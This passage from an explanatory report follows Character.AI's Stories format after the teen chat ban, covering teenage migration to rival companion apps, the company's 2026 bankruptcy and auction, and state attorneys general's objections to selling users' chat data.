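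Role-play could also help users approach painful experiences, because the fiction gave them some distance. A Story might still offer a little of this distance to a teenager who writes the premise, although the AI then decides how the situation develops. *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the Discord study, says the ban "silenced" creative and playful uses of AI along with the risky ones. Stories brought back some of that play but required much less invention from the teenager.

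### Did Stories keep its audience?

There are no known figures for how many people played Stories, how long they played or whether they came back. A total for all users wouldn't show how teenagers responded, because adults could play too. The useful figure would be the share of teenagers who had chatted before the ban and were still playing Stories a few months later. The one detailed account of playing a Story comes from an adult, TechRadar's reviewer, who found the choices restrictive.

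Some evidence suggests that teenagers went elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the ban, and small developers competing to attract them. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said his core users were aged "16 to 25, give or take". He said people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it".

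Another developer, Minh Luong, said that users of his platform OpenCharacter had arrived "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. By his count, OpenCharacter grew to 100,000 users, about 0.5 percent of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users. He didn't collect ages, so an unknown share of OpenCharacter's users were adults. Some may also have joined before the ban, since the article doesn't date the growth.

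*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about role-play, has a category for discussions of joining Character.AI or moving to other platforms. Users had also built tools to help one another move. But neither the study's category nor the developers' accounts show how many teenagers moved, and some may have used a rival for chat while still playing Stories.

Even a small migration to other chatbot sites matters for safety. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, many of these sites checked users' ages only by asking them to tick a box, and some developers could read users' private chats. Its reporters found one Character seeking a "perfect suicide partner". A teenager who moved to such a site could be worse off than in Character.AI's restricted chat, so the benefit of Stories depends partly on how many teenagers accepted it.

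### What the company built next

Character.AI continued to add formats in 2026, introducing a Books mode in the spring and c.ai Series in July. Series combined chat with microdramas (very short serial dramas) and was reportedly limited to adults. New chat styles followed in September.

The company offered Series alongside chat, whereas it had offered Stories as a replacement for chat. If the reported age limit was correct, the teenagers who had lost chat could not use this combination. The September styles also suggest that the company still considered conversation its main product for adults. None of this shows how Stories was doing, because a company might add fiction formats after either a success or a disappointment.

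Many users were unhappy with the app as a whole. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt on Reddit over advertisements, usage limits, stricter guardrails and a smaller choice of AI models.

### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running, and planned to wind it down if none appeared.

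*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court papers explain the bankruptcy more fully. The service was expensive to run and earned little, and the company also had enormous legal bills. The company acknowledged that its business would have been unsustainable even without those bills. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts the losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. These problems could have bankrupted the company however much teenagers liked Stories, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that they rejected it.

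Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI stop using its copyrighted characters. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the two companies signed a related agreement on 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. Faisal reports that Disney's licence covers code used for training and safety, but no user data or finished AI models.

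The platform went to auction on 1 December. The winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose name appears to be a joke about phrases that Characters overused. It bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the brand, website, apps and AI models. That would cover about four months of the reported losses. A fund managed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, owns the bidder, which was registered only on 13 November.

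### The dispute over users' data

Three days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. On 23 November, a coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia formally challenged the planned auction.

Their objections appear in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The proposed sale covered American users' chat histories, including those from the more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. The company would also hand over users' internet addresses and the risk scores it had given to people it flagged. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The objections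 were serious because some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with Characters posing as therapists.

Reports in early December conflicted on whether minors' data would be sold. On December 2, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the data was part of the sale and that the court had appointed an independent privacy expert to review the process. The same day, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. The announcement is the better source on the winning bid, while the attorneys general had been objecting to the terms proposed before the auction.

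Adults' data would still move with the platform so they could keep their Characters and chat histories. The transfer could include data from teenagers whom the company had mistaken for adults. The announcement doesn't explain how the company would identify which accounts belonged to minors and exclude them, or whether it would delete the data left behind.

### Whether Stories will continue

Stories was probably still running when the company filed for bankruptcy. That month, the company told users they could access all services, and the attorneys general treated Stories as a current feature in their first court notice. Hwb also lists Stories as open to under-18s, but its guide is undated.

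The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, intends to keep the platform going, but the sale announcement doesn't mention Stories. Character.AI built the format for teenagers, whose accounts will not be transferred to the new owner if the sale closes on the announced terms. Smirks and Pangs could keep Stories for adults and might let teenagers open new accounts, but it has announced no plans for either. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.
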